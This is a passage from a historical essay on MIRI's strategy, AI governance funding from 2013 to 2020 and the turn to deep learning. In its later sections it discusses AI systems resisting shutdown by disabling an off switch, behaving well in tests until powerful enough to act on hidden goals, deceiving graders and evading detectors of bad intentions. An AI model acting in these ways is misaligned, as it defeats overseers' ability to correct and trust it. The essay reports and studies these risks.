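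The institute explained that division itself when it announced its new direction in April 2013. It had consulted more than twenty outside advisers and decided to cut public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. MIRI (2013) still considered good strategic research valuable, but gave three reasons for spending only a minority of its research budget on it:

1. Good strategic research was hard to buy. Few people knew enough to do it, and newcomers could not easily catch up because nobody had clearly written down most of the existing analysis.
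2. MIRI had an advantage in Friendly AI, since Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical side.
3. Mathematics attracted academics more easily. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, had commented on a draft result within hours of its appearance on MIRI's blog. A strategic paper needed readers who already accepted several unusual assumptions.

These reasons make sense for research on, say, the speed of takeoff, but they apply less well to policy. Shulman and Armstrong had pointed out that scholars of nuclear weapons already had evidence and theories that would help with AI races, so there was a profession to hire from or collaborate with. By February 2014, Muehlhauser was also reporting that many graduate students wanted to know which strategy projects they could take on, although professors were not yet asking.

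In the 2013 conversation, Muehlhauser added that technical work attracted smarter people, and that some strategic lessons would come only from trying to solve the technical problems. He hoped the mathematicians would also think about strategy, and was organising a reading group on a draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to get them started. That would have produced a few people who understood both the technical problems and strategy, but not people who knew how governments work.

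The founders' aptitude for mathematics may explain MIRI's focus in 2013, but not why it did so little policy work before then. Muehlhauser said that MIRI had spent most of its history on things other than mathematics, such as strategy, community-building and training people to reason better. It had also run an annual public conference, the Singularity Summit, until shortly before its focus changed, so it could probably have organised a conference for officials.

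The explanation that there was no product to regulate comes partly from hindsight. Politicians paid more attention once the public could use powerful AI systems, but neither the 2013 nor the 2014 plan gives the lack of a product as a reason for leaving policy alone. In a related argument at the time, Shulman and Armstrong said it would be very hard to persuade politicians to give up the benefits of AI because of a distant and unpredictable danger. Sotala and Yampolskiy reported that a panel of the main American association of AI researchers was sceptical of the risk, and that the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner thought dedicated efforts could wait.

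Sotala and Yampolskiy answered by comparing AI to asteroids. Even on the pessimistic estimate that an asteroid large enough to threaten civilisation strikes every 100,000 years, the chance of a strike in the next century is no more than about 0.1%. People still think it worth studying how to deflect one. The chance of human-level AI within a century seemed much higher, so AI was worth studying too. Their argument supports early research on policy, including how to verify a treaty, but not early legislation. In 2003, Hibbard had also thought it too soon for a law.

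Some people feared that government attention would start a race. A friend warned Tomasik that governments might begin racing sooner if they took powerful AI seriously, leaving less time for work on Friendly AI. Tomasik also quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the US Army academy at West Point. They agreed that the government would not try to prevent powerful AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. One commenter suggested that if governments were overlooking AI's potential, the community should probably encourage them to keep overlooking it.

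But this fear did not keep the work secret. Before posting on LessWrong, Tomasik consulted people in two private conversations, and they generally thought publishing there would do more good than harm. Shulman had presented his paper on arms control at an open conference. Tomasik also wondered whether it might be good for governments to know, because two rival states could negotiate much more easily than a crowd of private developers. The fear may have discouraged people from approaching officials, but there is little evidence for that.

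The 2013 decision to cut outreach had little effect on policy work, because hardly any of the outreach was about policy. The institute had provisionally decided on the cut in mid-2012, when it began negotiating to sell the Singularity Summit. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, its remaining direct outreach in 2013 was mainly a new website, two electronic books, some local events and a few talks. Muehlhauser estimated that six of the talks, given at universities, technology companies and a conference for effective altruists, each drew 15 to 50 people. He thought the networking events where staff talked about superintelligence had achieved almost nothing.

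He was more impressed by Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction that had become the most common way for useful supporters to discover MIRI. The institute gave away more than 2,500 paperback copies of the opening chapters to schools, universities and companies. MIRI judged its outreach by how many donors and researchers it produced, and even a successful meeting with a legislator would have scored badly on that measure.

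In 2014 MIRI went further in the same direction, planning to finish a few strategy projects and then leave most of that work, and most public outreach, to others. These were FHI and two newer organisations, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, which MIRI associated with MIT. All three had university connections and prestige that MIRI lacked. But MIRI counted on the two newer ones for strategy work only "if they hire researchers".

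## What changed between 2015 and 2020?

The new organisations hired researchers, and a large foundation began paying for more. In 2014, anyone who wanted to study how governments might handle advanced AI had almost nowhere to do it. By 2020 they could apply to research centres in Oxford and Washington, with help from a specialist careers adviser. These researchers wrote papers, briefed officials and drew up principles, but they seldom asked governments to pass binding laws.

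### A book, a conference and a funder

Most of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is about how a superintelligence might arise and how its makers might control it. Near the end, Bostrom turned to what everyone else could do and recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Like Yudkowsky in 2001, and for the same reason, he thought superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology. He also saw a benefit in delay, because it would give people more time to work on control.

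Bostrom expected collaboration between AI projects to reduce haste and the risk of conflict. He proposed a "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. A company could sign up in advance at little expected cost by promising to share any profits above some astronomical level, since it was unlikely to earn that much. He was appealing more to AI developers than to legislators.

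In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about catastrophe, and published an open letter with a list of research priorities. Well-known computer scientists signed it. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary study from the same year, found reason to worry whether they thought losing control of an AI was a serious danger or had signed without thinking about it. In the second case, the people best placed to examine the danger were not doing so. Since this reasoning gives the same answer either way, the letter is better evidence that the subject had become respectable than that the danger was real.

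Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million to pass on to researchers, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) added more. In July 2015 the institute divided about $7 million among 37 projects. Most of them were technical, but $1.5 million went to Nick Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy.

The 2015 study listed what a donor could support: technical research, research in law, ethics, economics and policy, and education about these subjects. The list did not include campaigning for legislation. Dario Amodei, who then worked at the Chinese company Baidu and later co-founded Anthropic, was one of the foundation's advisers. He suggested that the effect of AI on relations between states might be one of the most serious and least studied risks. For example, nuclear deterrence could be upset if one country expected another to automate its military strategy.

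Karnofsky had declined to recommend the Singularity Institute to donors in 2012, but in May 2016 he announced that Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a major priority. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A longer post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the chance of developing such AI within twenty years at 10% or more. Karnofsky had long considered the problem important and neglected but doubted that anyone could do useful work on it so early. Conversations about open technical problems changed his mind. He was more tentative about policy, where he wanted experts to work out how governments, companies and researchers should respond in different scenarios.

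### What makes superintelligence a special case

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018) was the new field's first systematic account of the policy problem. Bostrom first drafted it in 2016 with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who had studied the causes of war, and Carrick Flynn, their colleague at FHI. The paper used "governance" to include norms and arrangements that come from AI companies, investors and charities, as well as the actions of states. Hibbard and Yudkowsky had argued in 2003 about what Congress should do, but under this broader definition a person could work on governance without asking Congress for anything.

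Because people disagree about politics, Bostrom and colleagues asked how the prospect of superintelligence should shift each set of political values, rather than defending one set. For example, someone who now gives economic equality weight *X* should give it weight *f<sub>Y</sub>*(*X*) under special circumstances *Y*. The group called this a "vector field" because, like a map covered in arrows, it shows which way to move from any starting point. The method is useful only if *f* is fairly simple, because there would be no general lesson if every ideology needed its own answer.

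Suppose one politician cares a great deal about the world's poor and another cares only slightly. Today they would disagree about the foreign aid budget. But if one state became so rich that 0.1% of its GDP could give everybody in the world an excellent life, both politicians should want it to give at least that much. Raising the figure to 1% or 10% would matter far less than making sure it was not zero.

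Bostrom and colleagues listed thirteen special circumstances and drew twelve aims from them.

| Area | What would be unusual | What policy should aim for |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Enormous possible gains; a risk of extinction that is not very small; the chance of a catastrophic failure of global coordination; change too fast for existing institutions | Progress that is prompt and ends in safe superintelligence; good safety techniques and cautious builders; drastic measures to stabilise the world if nothing else will prevent catastrophe; political order |
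| Allocation | Everyone shares the risk; wealth and power may change hands abruptly; nobody yet knows who will win; there may be vast wealth to share | Some benefit for everyone; a small part of the wealth for any goal that few people oppose; continuity |
| Population | Digital minds might suffer unnoticed; they could copy themselves very quickly | No mistreatment of such minds; a coordinated policy on creating new ones |
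| Process | Unfamiliar, deep and technical questions; very fast events; old principles, such as consent, that may stop working | Wisdom and technical understanding; quick decisions; rules that can adapt |

Bostrom and colleagues argued that the benefits of AI should be shared because everyone bears the risk. A little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI could still die if somebody built it badly, so they thought fairness required that she gain if it went well. They also argued that sharing is in nearly everybody's interest while nobody knows who will build superintelligence. Most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives, although the average is one life either way.

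This is a reason to negotiate early, because a country or company that is clearly winning has less need to insure against losing. This argument is hard to reconcile with the view, common among the same people, that it was too soon for governments to act.

Other items on the list are in tension with each other. Bostrom and colleagues wanted decisions that could take effect worldwide much faster than countries usually negotiate and ratify treaties. They thought somebody might need to be able to set up a singleton, impose intensive global surveillance or suppress dangerous knowledge, so the old plan remained as a fallback. A body that could do these things quickly would be hard to hold to account. They did not say who should have these powers, and left concrete proposals to later research.

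### Time to test

Dafoe made the case for the new field in a 2017 talk to effective altruists in Boston. He began by pointing out that a few very large wars account for most war deaths, so a researcher who studied only the more common, smaller wars would miss most of the harm. He thought AI called for the same attention to rare disasters. In a survey he had helped run, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, with human extinction as an example, and Dafoe remarked that industries do not often say this about their own work.

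His argument for working on governance began with a conjecture that developers might be able to test a finished AI as companies test a new drug if they had enough time, but that checking its goals might be almost impossible if they had none. Whether the AI is safe would then depend partly on whether its builders are in a race, and preventing races is a job for people who understand politics. The comparison with drugs is weakest for the kind of AI that Yudkowsky feared, which might behave well in every test until it was powerful enough to act on its real goals. Extra time would help with that kind of AI only if somebody used it to find a better method than testing.

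An audience member asked why humanity should not refuse to build something with a 5% chance of causing extinction. Dafoe replied that AI might also cure diseases such as Alzheimer's, and that stopping AI progress was in any case "politically infeasible". He did not explain why at the time. Yudkowsky had said much the same in 2001, but he went on to oppose regulation in general, whereas Dafoe wanted to recruit people to study it.

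Dafoe said he had no prescription yet for what an AI governance board might look like. The UN General Assembly seems legitimate because every country has a vote, but it is not very effective, and powerful states may reject an ideal design. He wanted any body that took charge to have a written constitution committed to the common good, enough transparency for outsiders to check that it was following the constitution, and a peaceful way to replace its leaders.

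He judged that AI strategy was about where technical safety had been two years earlier, when only a handful of people in the world worked on it full-time. He found that political scientists took the subject seriously but that their discipline did not entirely support research on the future. Someone at Yale asked him how he would be empirical about something that had not happened.

In August 2018 Dafoe published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, which divided the field into three parts. The technical landscape covered what AI could do and how fast it might improve. AI politics covered how companies, governments and the public were likely to behave, and ideal governance covered what they should choose if they could cooperate. The agenda is mostly a long list of questions, as one would expect from a field two or three years old.

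### Principles and promises

While researchers worked on the questions, AI developers began to make public commitments. FLI held a second conference in January 2017, at Asilomar in California, where the biologists had met in 1975. It produced 23 principles. One was that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and the last was a version of Bostrom's common good principle. Dafoe hoped that different communities would agree on principles like these and then build them into institutions so that the principles would last.

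In February 2018 researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI. They questioned the custom of publishing everything and suggested that researchers in risky areas might, for example, assess the danger of a paper before releasing it or give access to a powerful system only under licence.

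OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI laboratory, released its Charter two months later. It promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". This was one of the remedies suggested by the 2013 race model. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values and how close the rival was, and a competitor in a race is a poor judge of both.

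*Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues from a 2018 Foresight Institute workshop, quoted this promise as a hopeful sign. It reported a "recent upturn" in work on coordination and policy, and listed about ten new projects as evidence. DeepMind had set up an ethics and society unit, FHI had launched its Governance of AI Program, and 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to effective altruists, had hired an AI policy specialist.

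The biggest new institution came in 2019, when Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence agencies' research agency, founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million over five years, and *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* describes the grant as Open Philanthropy's largest AI-risk recommendation of the year. CSET studied computer chips, the AI workforce and competition between the United States and China, and advised officials. Most of its readers cared about national security and could find its reports useful without having heard of superintelligence.

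### Counting the money and the people

In 2015 MIRI and FHI each had a budget of about $1 million a year. CSET's grant was about $11 million a year, more than five times their combined budgets. Governance had been marginal in a very small field, and within five years it received one of the field's largest grants.

The comparison overstates the support for governance, because CSET worked mainly on more immediate and ordinary problems than those that had worried MIRI. FLI's first round of grants is a better guide to how people thinking about advanced AI divided their money. About a fifth went to the Oxford and Cambridge policy centre, and nearly all the rest went to technical work.

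Spending on governance and technical research is harder to compare for the whole period. Open Philanthropy's grants often paid for several kinds of work at the same organisation, so a list of them does not give separate totals for the two fields.

Estimates of staff numbers are just as rough. The Foresight workshop listed 51 participants, including AI researchers, security experts and people from cryptocurrency companies. The white paper links four of them to FHI's governance programme, one of the largest groups of its kind. These figures would fit a few dozen full-time specialists worldwide, though that is a guess.

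### Too soon for laws

Some people did call for binding rules. Musk urged governments to regulate AI research, and FLI campaigned against autonomous weapons. The white paper discussed a proposal by Yampolskiy and a co-author for a "Benevolent AGI Treaty", with a global task force to enforce safety guidelines. But most of the workshop's recommendations were about building trust, sharing curricula and encouraging safety research.

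Duettmann and her co-authors had little faith in governments to lead. They argued that the US government had been losing its ability to carry out any kind of policy since about the 1970s, and they expected Congress, the White House and the courts to largely ignore advanced AI. The Trump administration had just promised not to go about "conquering imaginary beasts". They thought researchers and companies could develop safety norms first, shun anyone who broke them, and let governments turn the norms into law later. They admitted that social pressure might be too weak when the stakes were so high and nobody could learn from mistakes.

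Like Shulman and Armstrong, they thought an AI race would be harder to control than the nuclear race had been, and they added that AI was getting cheaper to develop. But some of their own evidence suggested otherwise. They noted that university students lacked the leading companies' enormous computing power. They also cited a 2017 survey that found 45 projects trying to build AGI, more than half in the United States and almost all the rest in allied countries. If only a few companies had the computing power and only a few friendly governments had authority over them, regulation might have been easier than the comparison with nuclear weapons suggested.

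The following year, *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) sorted proposals by how many AIs they would make safe. A local solution, such as an alignment method, protects people from one AI, while a global solution protects them from every AI on Earth. Turchin and colleagues judged that most proposals were local, including most of those in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey. They did not make a systematic count, but their conclusion fits the community's history.

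Yudkowsky had used "local" differently from Turchin and colleagues, to mean a plan that a small group could carry out. His plan to build one Friendly AI fit that definition, but it was global in their sense because the AI would then prevent all others from doing harm. Most of the technical research that followed included no plan for preventing harm from other AIs. Turchin and colleagues pointed out that an alignment method becomes a global solution only if an international agreement makes everyone use it or the first AI built with it takes control. People who worked on alignment in these years were therefore relying on one or the other, whether or not they had thought about which.

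Turchin and colleagues divided the global solutions into four groups: preventing advanced AI altogether, letting one AI prevent the rest, relying on many AIs to police one another, and merging with the machines. They observed that few people argued for a ban, for much the same reasons Yudkowsky had given in 2001. They considered a UN inspectorate like the one Hibbard had proposed, but thought it would need the power to use force and would amount to a world government for AI. They expected no support for one without a spectacular accident, such as a computer virus that crashed hundreds of airplanes into nuclear power plants.

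Like Hibbard, they saw chip factories as a possible point of control. There were only about 200 in the world, each costing billions of dollars, and closing them might slow AI drastically. But they feared the world might already have enough chips to build a dangerous AI, and they thought any such limit would need global coordination first.

The funders had a different reason for holding back. Karnofsky expected early laws to be bad ones. He believed that publicity about AI risk had already contributed to crude or inaccurate press stories, and that such stories could lead to "premature and/or counterproductive regulation". So Open Philanthropy had to be careful even about raising awareness. Bostrom and colleagues had similar worries about governments rushing through rules in a period of upheaval. But governments are more likely to rush if nobody has prepared better rules in advance, so this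 is also a reason to draft laws early.

Muehlhauser had left MIRI for Open Philanthropy, and at the end of 2020 he explained how it chose its grants. His example of success was a law that grew out of foundation-funded research. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, two foundations paid for a study of what might happen to its nuclear weapons. One foundation's president arranged for the researchers to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a bill later that year. By 2013 the resulting programme had helped former Soviet states dismantle or eliminate more than 7,600 warheads.

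In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Muehlhauser did not know which AI laws to support. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might let countries with lower safety standards take the lead. Faster AI progress might make politics less zero-sum, or it might leave too little time to prepare. He called this "sign uncertainty", meaning that a donor can't tell whether a successful grant would do good or harm.

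He used an example to show how to value a grant. If $1 million has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, it produces 40 units on average, at $25,000 each. If the 40% is really a 25% chance of 100 units of benefit and a 15% chance of 100 units of harm, the grant is just as likely to have an effect, but the average net benefit falls to 10 units, at $100,000 each.

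That is a sensible reason for a donor to spend the money on something else, but a weaker reason for nobody to work on legislation, because leaving AI unregulated could also turn out well or badly. Drafting a law is also much cheaper than passing one, and it lets people find the law's flaws. Muehlhauser funded research partly to discover which goals were worth pursuing. Nearly six years after the Puerto Rico conference, he wrote that Open Philanthropy still had no concrete list of such goals, because its expectations kept changing as it learned more.

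## How did deep learning undermine the plan?

In 2020, while Open Philanthropy was still looking for policy goals, MIRI was giving up on its main technical project, an attempt to find an alternative to deep learning. Deep learning was the method behind nearly all the AI systems that had begun to work well. Programmers build a large network of simple calculations and adjust it on examples until it gives the answers they want, without writing down how it should think. The Friendly AI programme had assumed that somebody would design the first superintelligence and understand the design.

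### Trained instead of designed

In 2001 Yudkowsky set out to describe the "design features and cognitive architecture" that a benevolent AI would need. Its goals would be in a part of the program that its makers had written and could revise.

A network with a single adjustable number shows how training differs from setting values by hand. Suppose the network multiplies its input by *w*, which starts at 1, and the only training example pairs the input 2 with the output 6. The network outputs 2, which is too low, so the training program raises *w* by an amount that depends on the error. With one common rule, *w* goes to 2.6, then to 2.92, and settles at 3 without anyone typing in that value. Engineers call this procedure gradient descent, and OpenAI used it to set the 175 billion numbers in GPT-3, the language model it announced in 2020.

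Nobody can read GPT-3's 175 billion parameters the way one can look at a network with a single weight of 3 and see that it triples its input. GPT-3 contains no readable statement of its goals, so a proof that those goals are good has nothing to start from. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that an inspector could not verify an AI's friendliness by examining its design, and the builders of a trained system can't do so either.

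The small network has another problem. The rules "multiply by 3", "add 4" and "square it and add 2" all turn 2 into 6, but they turn 10 into 30, 14 and 102. Training eliminates only the rules that fail on the examples. Real systems learn from billions of examples, which leaves far less room for surprises. But nobody can include in training the cases that matter most for safety, such as a real chance for the system to overpower the people in charge.

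Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, compared training with evolution. Natural selection rewarded human ancestors only for leaving descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. He concluded that even very thorough training towards a goal does not instil that goal in the system. Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, had made the same comparison in *2018 Update*. An obvious reply is that evolution had no supervisor, while AI developers choose the examples and can adjust every number in the network. Yudkowsky expected such replies and thought they ignored the only known case in which an optimising process had produced general intelligence. That case is a reason for concern, but a single case is weak evidence for a general law.

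### MIRI looks for other foundations

From 2013, MIRI worked mainly on "agent foundations", the mathematics of a reasoning system that is part of the world it reasons about. Its mission was to develop formal tools for the "clean design and analysis" of general AI systems (quoted in EA Forum, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) started from the premise that nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so a superintelligence would by default have a reason to take the resources people are using.

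One of the problems was how to build a machine that lets people switch it off. If the machine expects 9 points for finishing its task and none for being switched off, it does better by disabling the switch. If being switched off earns it 12 points, it will try to get somebody to press the switch. If being switched off also earns it exactly 9, it has no preference, so it has no reason to keep the switch working. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that MIRI had tried and failed to find a formula for a machine that would accept being shut down without seeking it.

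Another problem concerned a machine that designs its own successor and needs proof that the successor reasons soundly. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that a consistent system of logic cannot prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true, so the machine cannot fully trust a successor that reasons as it does. Soares reported in 2018 that he had come across a solution to the original version of this problem while working on something else. He also counted logical induction among MIRI's successes. It is a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

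An engineer could not have used any of this to give a network like GPT-3 a goal, and Soares said it wasn't meant for that. He wanted "deconfusion", which he illustrated with how his own understanding of infinity had changed. At ten he could not make sense of 8 plus infinity still being infinity, and neither could the best mathematicians of 1700. At twenty he could, because he had learned better concepts that later mathematicians had developed. He hoped that MIRI could work out better concepts for words like "optimisation" and pass them on to whoever built the first AGI.

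MIRI paid some attention to machine learning. Taylor et al. (2016), for example, studied how to specify goals for AI systems and found that simple formulas for a goal usually reward behaviour that nobody intended. By 2017 MIRI's view of the wider situation had changed, and it told its donors that it would explore new directions alongside agent foundations. It later called 2017 a big transitional year, in which its projects came to depend much more on hands-on programming.

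The most ambitious of the new directions was to replace gradient descent. Soares wanted a method of optimisation that worked on as wide a range of problems as gradient descent, but that people could understand and align from the beginning. He thought that an AGI built on principles like those of current systems would be "too opaque to align in practice", even if researchers made current systems much more robust. He didn't expect the new method to be as fast or efficient as deep learning, and he warned that it would not be able to classify pictures of cats any time soon. Much of the code was in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. Good engineers could contribute to this work, whereas the earlier research had needed an unusual kind of mathematician.

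A transparent method that is slower than the opaque one has the same difficulty as the careful team of 2008, because other developers would have to choose it over something that already worked. Soares hoped they would learn from it even if they did not use the software.

He also announced that MIRI would keep new results private by default, so outsiders could not judge how the work was going. In December 2019 the institute reported steady progress but disappointing results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was unsure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. They stopped partly because they thought they were moving too slowly for the time left. MIRI spent slightly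 more than $7.4 million that year, including the cost of moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic. Some researchers left and others tried to rescue parts of the project.

One private project failed after about three years, which is weak evidence that no transparent alternative to deep learning exists and better evidence that a small group could not find one quickly. The failure did not lead MIRI's leaders to prefer other people's methods, and they remained just as pessimistic about them.

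People still disagree about the record as a whole. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one employee, speaking personally, called agent foundations a "slam dunk at the time" because its ideas had become basic to how researchers discuss agency. The employee thought a later push, which they dated to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. An early contributor to agent foundations has described it as an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy with little connection to the AI systems that companies are now developing. Both may be right, if the theory helped people think about agents in general without helping them control trained agents.

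### Computing power beat insight

In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered questions from invited researchers in an online chat, and MIRI published the transcript that November. He said he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity systems needed to begin generalising, and by how quickly they improved with more computing power. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, he had relied on self-improvement to explain a sudden jump in ability. He now thought developers might reach human level or somewhat beyond it merely by making systems larger. He still thought events had turned out much closer to his side of the debate than to Hanson's, but he conceded that AI might spend a while at "interesting not-superintelligent levels" before any runaway improvement. He wasn't sure this would help. It would at least give governments something to react to, unlike the hard takeoff he had described in his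 earlier writing.

The plan to build the right AI first depended on the people with the most insight leading the field. If larger computers are enough to advance AI, a laboratory can take the lead without understanding what it has made. Soares noted that humanity could reach AGI without clear concepts, because evolution had produced intelligence through a process that involved no understanding.

A small nonprofit could not compete on those terms. In 2008, Yudkowsky's example of a local strategy had been raising a hundred million dollars. At its 2020 rate of spending, MIRI would have needed more than 13 years to spend that much. Its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, had given it a little over $14.7 million in total by July 2022, or about two years' spending.

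In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky said that he had "a few stupid ideas" to try, but that testing them would take large, secret machine-learning projects run by trustworthy people, and he knew of nobody who could do that. One participant thought it sounded possible, since it needed perhaps five people and enough money for the computing. Twenty years after proposing to build the first AI, Yudkowsky was willing to consider working inside DeepMind or with Redwood Research, a new alignment organisation, though Redwood had not yet shown that it could build systems on the scale of GPT-3. He thought Anthropic might not have the time or interest.

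### Less time than they had hoped for

The people making these plans also came to expect AGI sooner. In 2013 Yudkowsky could still talk about AI projects thirty years away. By 2018 Soares wrote that many at MIRI were somewhat alarmed by the speed of machine learning. In 2021 he put the chance of AGI by 2070 at about 85%. He recalled people saying fifteen years earlier that AGI was far off because computers could not recognise images, play Go or help programmers. Computers could now do all of these, and sceptics could only point to obstacles they could not name precisely. He admitted that the world might look much the same even if AGI were still some way off.

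In the autumn of 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected AGI. The median forecast was 9 years, or about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, pulled up by one answer of 52 years, and the majority expected AGI in less than ten. The respondents were a small group who had chosen to work on the danger from AI, so the poll records MIRI's expectations and is not an independent forecast. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had just surprised some of them, who now thought it more plausible that somebody could build a catastrophic AI with few or no new ideas.

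Nine years is not short compared with Yudkowsky's original deadline of 2010. But by 2023 MIRI believed there was a hard problem to solve first, and that it needed far more time than it was likely to get.

A commenter on MIRI's announcement drew a more hopeful lesson from the same record. They estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century had similarly spent decades looking for the ether, until Einstein dropped the idea of absolute rest. The commenter's argument was that failure by a few like-minded people does not show that the problem is unsolvable, and that conceptual progress can come suddenly. That is true, but nobody can plan around such progress without knowing when it will come.

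### "There's no plan"

Yudkowsky became close to hopeless. In the 2021 chat he called the situation "incredibly grim" and said he saw no way out through hard work alone. Asked whether the problem was technical or a failure to coordinate, he said it was technical, and that even a few cooperating companies or major governments could not stop somebody else from building a dangerous AGI between three months and two years later. The participant replied that this sounded like a coordination problem, since humanity could not agree to leave AGI unbuilt. Yudkowsky said he hadn't been considering a humanity with "a collective telepathic hivemind". He had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in computing, but he was sure Earth would not.

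On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The title was a joke, but a colleague confirmed that the pessimism was sincere. According to *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on LessWrong, he argued that people should try to maximise the log odds of survival, where the odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction. Going from a 1% to a 2% chance of survival roughly doubles the odds, as does going from 50% to 67%, so the two improvements count about equally. This measure is good for staying motivated when the chances are tiny but poor for comparing plans, because the larger improvement raises the chance of survival by 17 percentage points and the smaller one by only 1. The critic accepted the goal for the sake of argument but found the slogan depressing.

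His colleagues did not all agree with him. In a survey about a year earlier, five MIRI researchers had put the chance of disaster at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

That June, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect failure. He said he was no longer asking for proof or for perfect values. He would have accepted a powerful AI that had less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought that a textbook from a century in the future would probably let people align a superintelligence in six months, so the task was possible in principle. The core of his case against doing it with deep learning runs roughly as follows:

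1. The AI has to be powerful enough to stop everybody else from building a dangerous one, so an error in its goals could kill everyone.
2. Developers cannot train it in situations where errors are fatal. They have to train weaker systems in safe conditions and hope that the good behaviour carries over.
3. Training rewards what a system does. It does not determine which goals inside the system produce the behaviour.
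4. A capable system can earn a good score by deceiving the people who grade it. If developers train it against a detector of bad intentions, they partly train it to have intentions that are harder to detect.
5. Nobody can read its goals from the numbers.

He also rejected both designs that MIRI had relied on. He thought an AI that carries out humanity's extrapolated wishes was too complicated to get right on the first attempt. He considered a limited AI that accepts correction less hopeless, but thought that accepting correction conflicts with the kind of reasoning that makes a general intelligence effective.

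The first step rests on Yudkowsky's political judgment that humanity could not just decide against building AGI, because chips were everywhere and researchers kept publishing better algorithms. He thought that if the leading developers all held back, they would only postpone the disaster unless hardware and software both stopped improving. If governments could restrict who builds such systems, nobody would need an AI strong enough to disable everyone else's, and developers could keep working longer with weaker systems that they can test. The other steps depend on how well good behaviour carries over from weak systems to strong ones, which nobody had measured at the levels of ability he had in mind.

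### Working with the systems that exist

Other researchers thought deep learning had ended one technical plan but left plenty of technical work to do. They thought that if trained networks were going to become powerful, somebody should learn to align them. Paul Christiano was the best-known advocate of this approach, which people came to call prosaic alignment because it doesn't require a new theory of intelligence. It also had supporters inside MIRI. In 2020, the year the institute gave up its alternative to gradient descent, its researcher Evan Hubinger published a comparison of 11 such proposals. He asked whether each one trained the system towards the right goal, whether the system would really adopt that goal, and whether the method could compete with less careful ones on training and performance.

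Christiano's proposal, amplification and distillation, is meant to build a stronger system from a weak one that people can trust. A person answers a hard question by dividing it among several copies of an AI assistant and combining their work. This is slow, so developers train a new AI to give the same answer directly. The person then uses copies of the new AI to answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. With ten assistants that each do an hour's work, the first cycle yields ten hours' worth of thought, the second a hundred, and the third a thousand.

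Yudkowsky objected that each new AI would be an imperfect copy of the slow process it replaced. If every cycle preserved 95% of what made the answers trustworthy, only about 60% would remain after ten cycles. Researchers would have to run experiments to find out whether errors build up like this or the person catches them.

Another proposal, AI safety via debate, has two AIs argue in front of a human judge. It relies on people often being able to check an argument they could not have thought of, as they can follow a proof they could not have found. Yudkowsky replied, much as he had to Karnofsky about tool AI, that a superintelligence could persuade people of falsehoods. An anonymous participant in the 2021 chat proposed starting with AIs that automate only tasks people already know how to check. Yudkowsky thought somebody would steal a leading company's code and build a superintelligence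 the easy way long before the careful method succeeded.

He was almost as gloomy about interpretability, the attempt to work out what the numbers inside a network do. He expected Chris Olah, its leading figure, to achieve "far too little" far too late. He thought the work would produce attractive diagrams of a network's attention but wouldn't show people whether the network was plotting to kill them. But he considered Olah and Christiano exceptional in a field whose output he otherwise thought mostly fake, pointless or predictable. Another participant replied that people solve big problems by solving many small ones.

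The companies that build the leading systems set up their own alignment teams, and their products offer some evidence for the hopeful view. A current chatbot can explain why a world full of smiling mannequins would not make anybody happy, although nobody wrote a definition of happiness into it. In 2003, Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued over how a machine could learn this. But a system that can describe what people want may not act on it, and trained systems still do things their developers did not intend.

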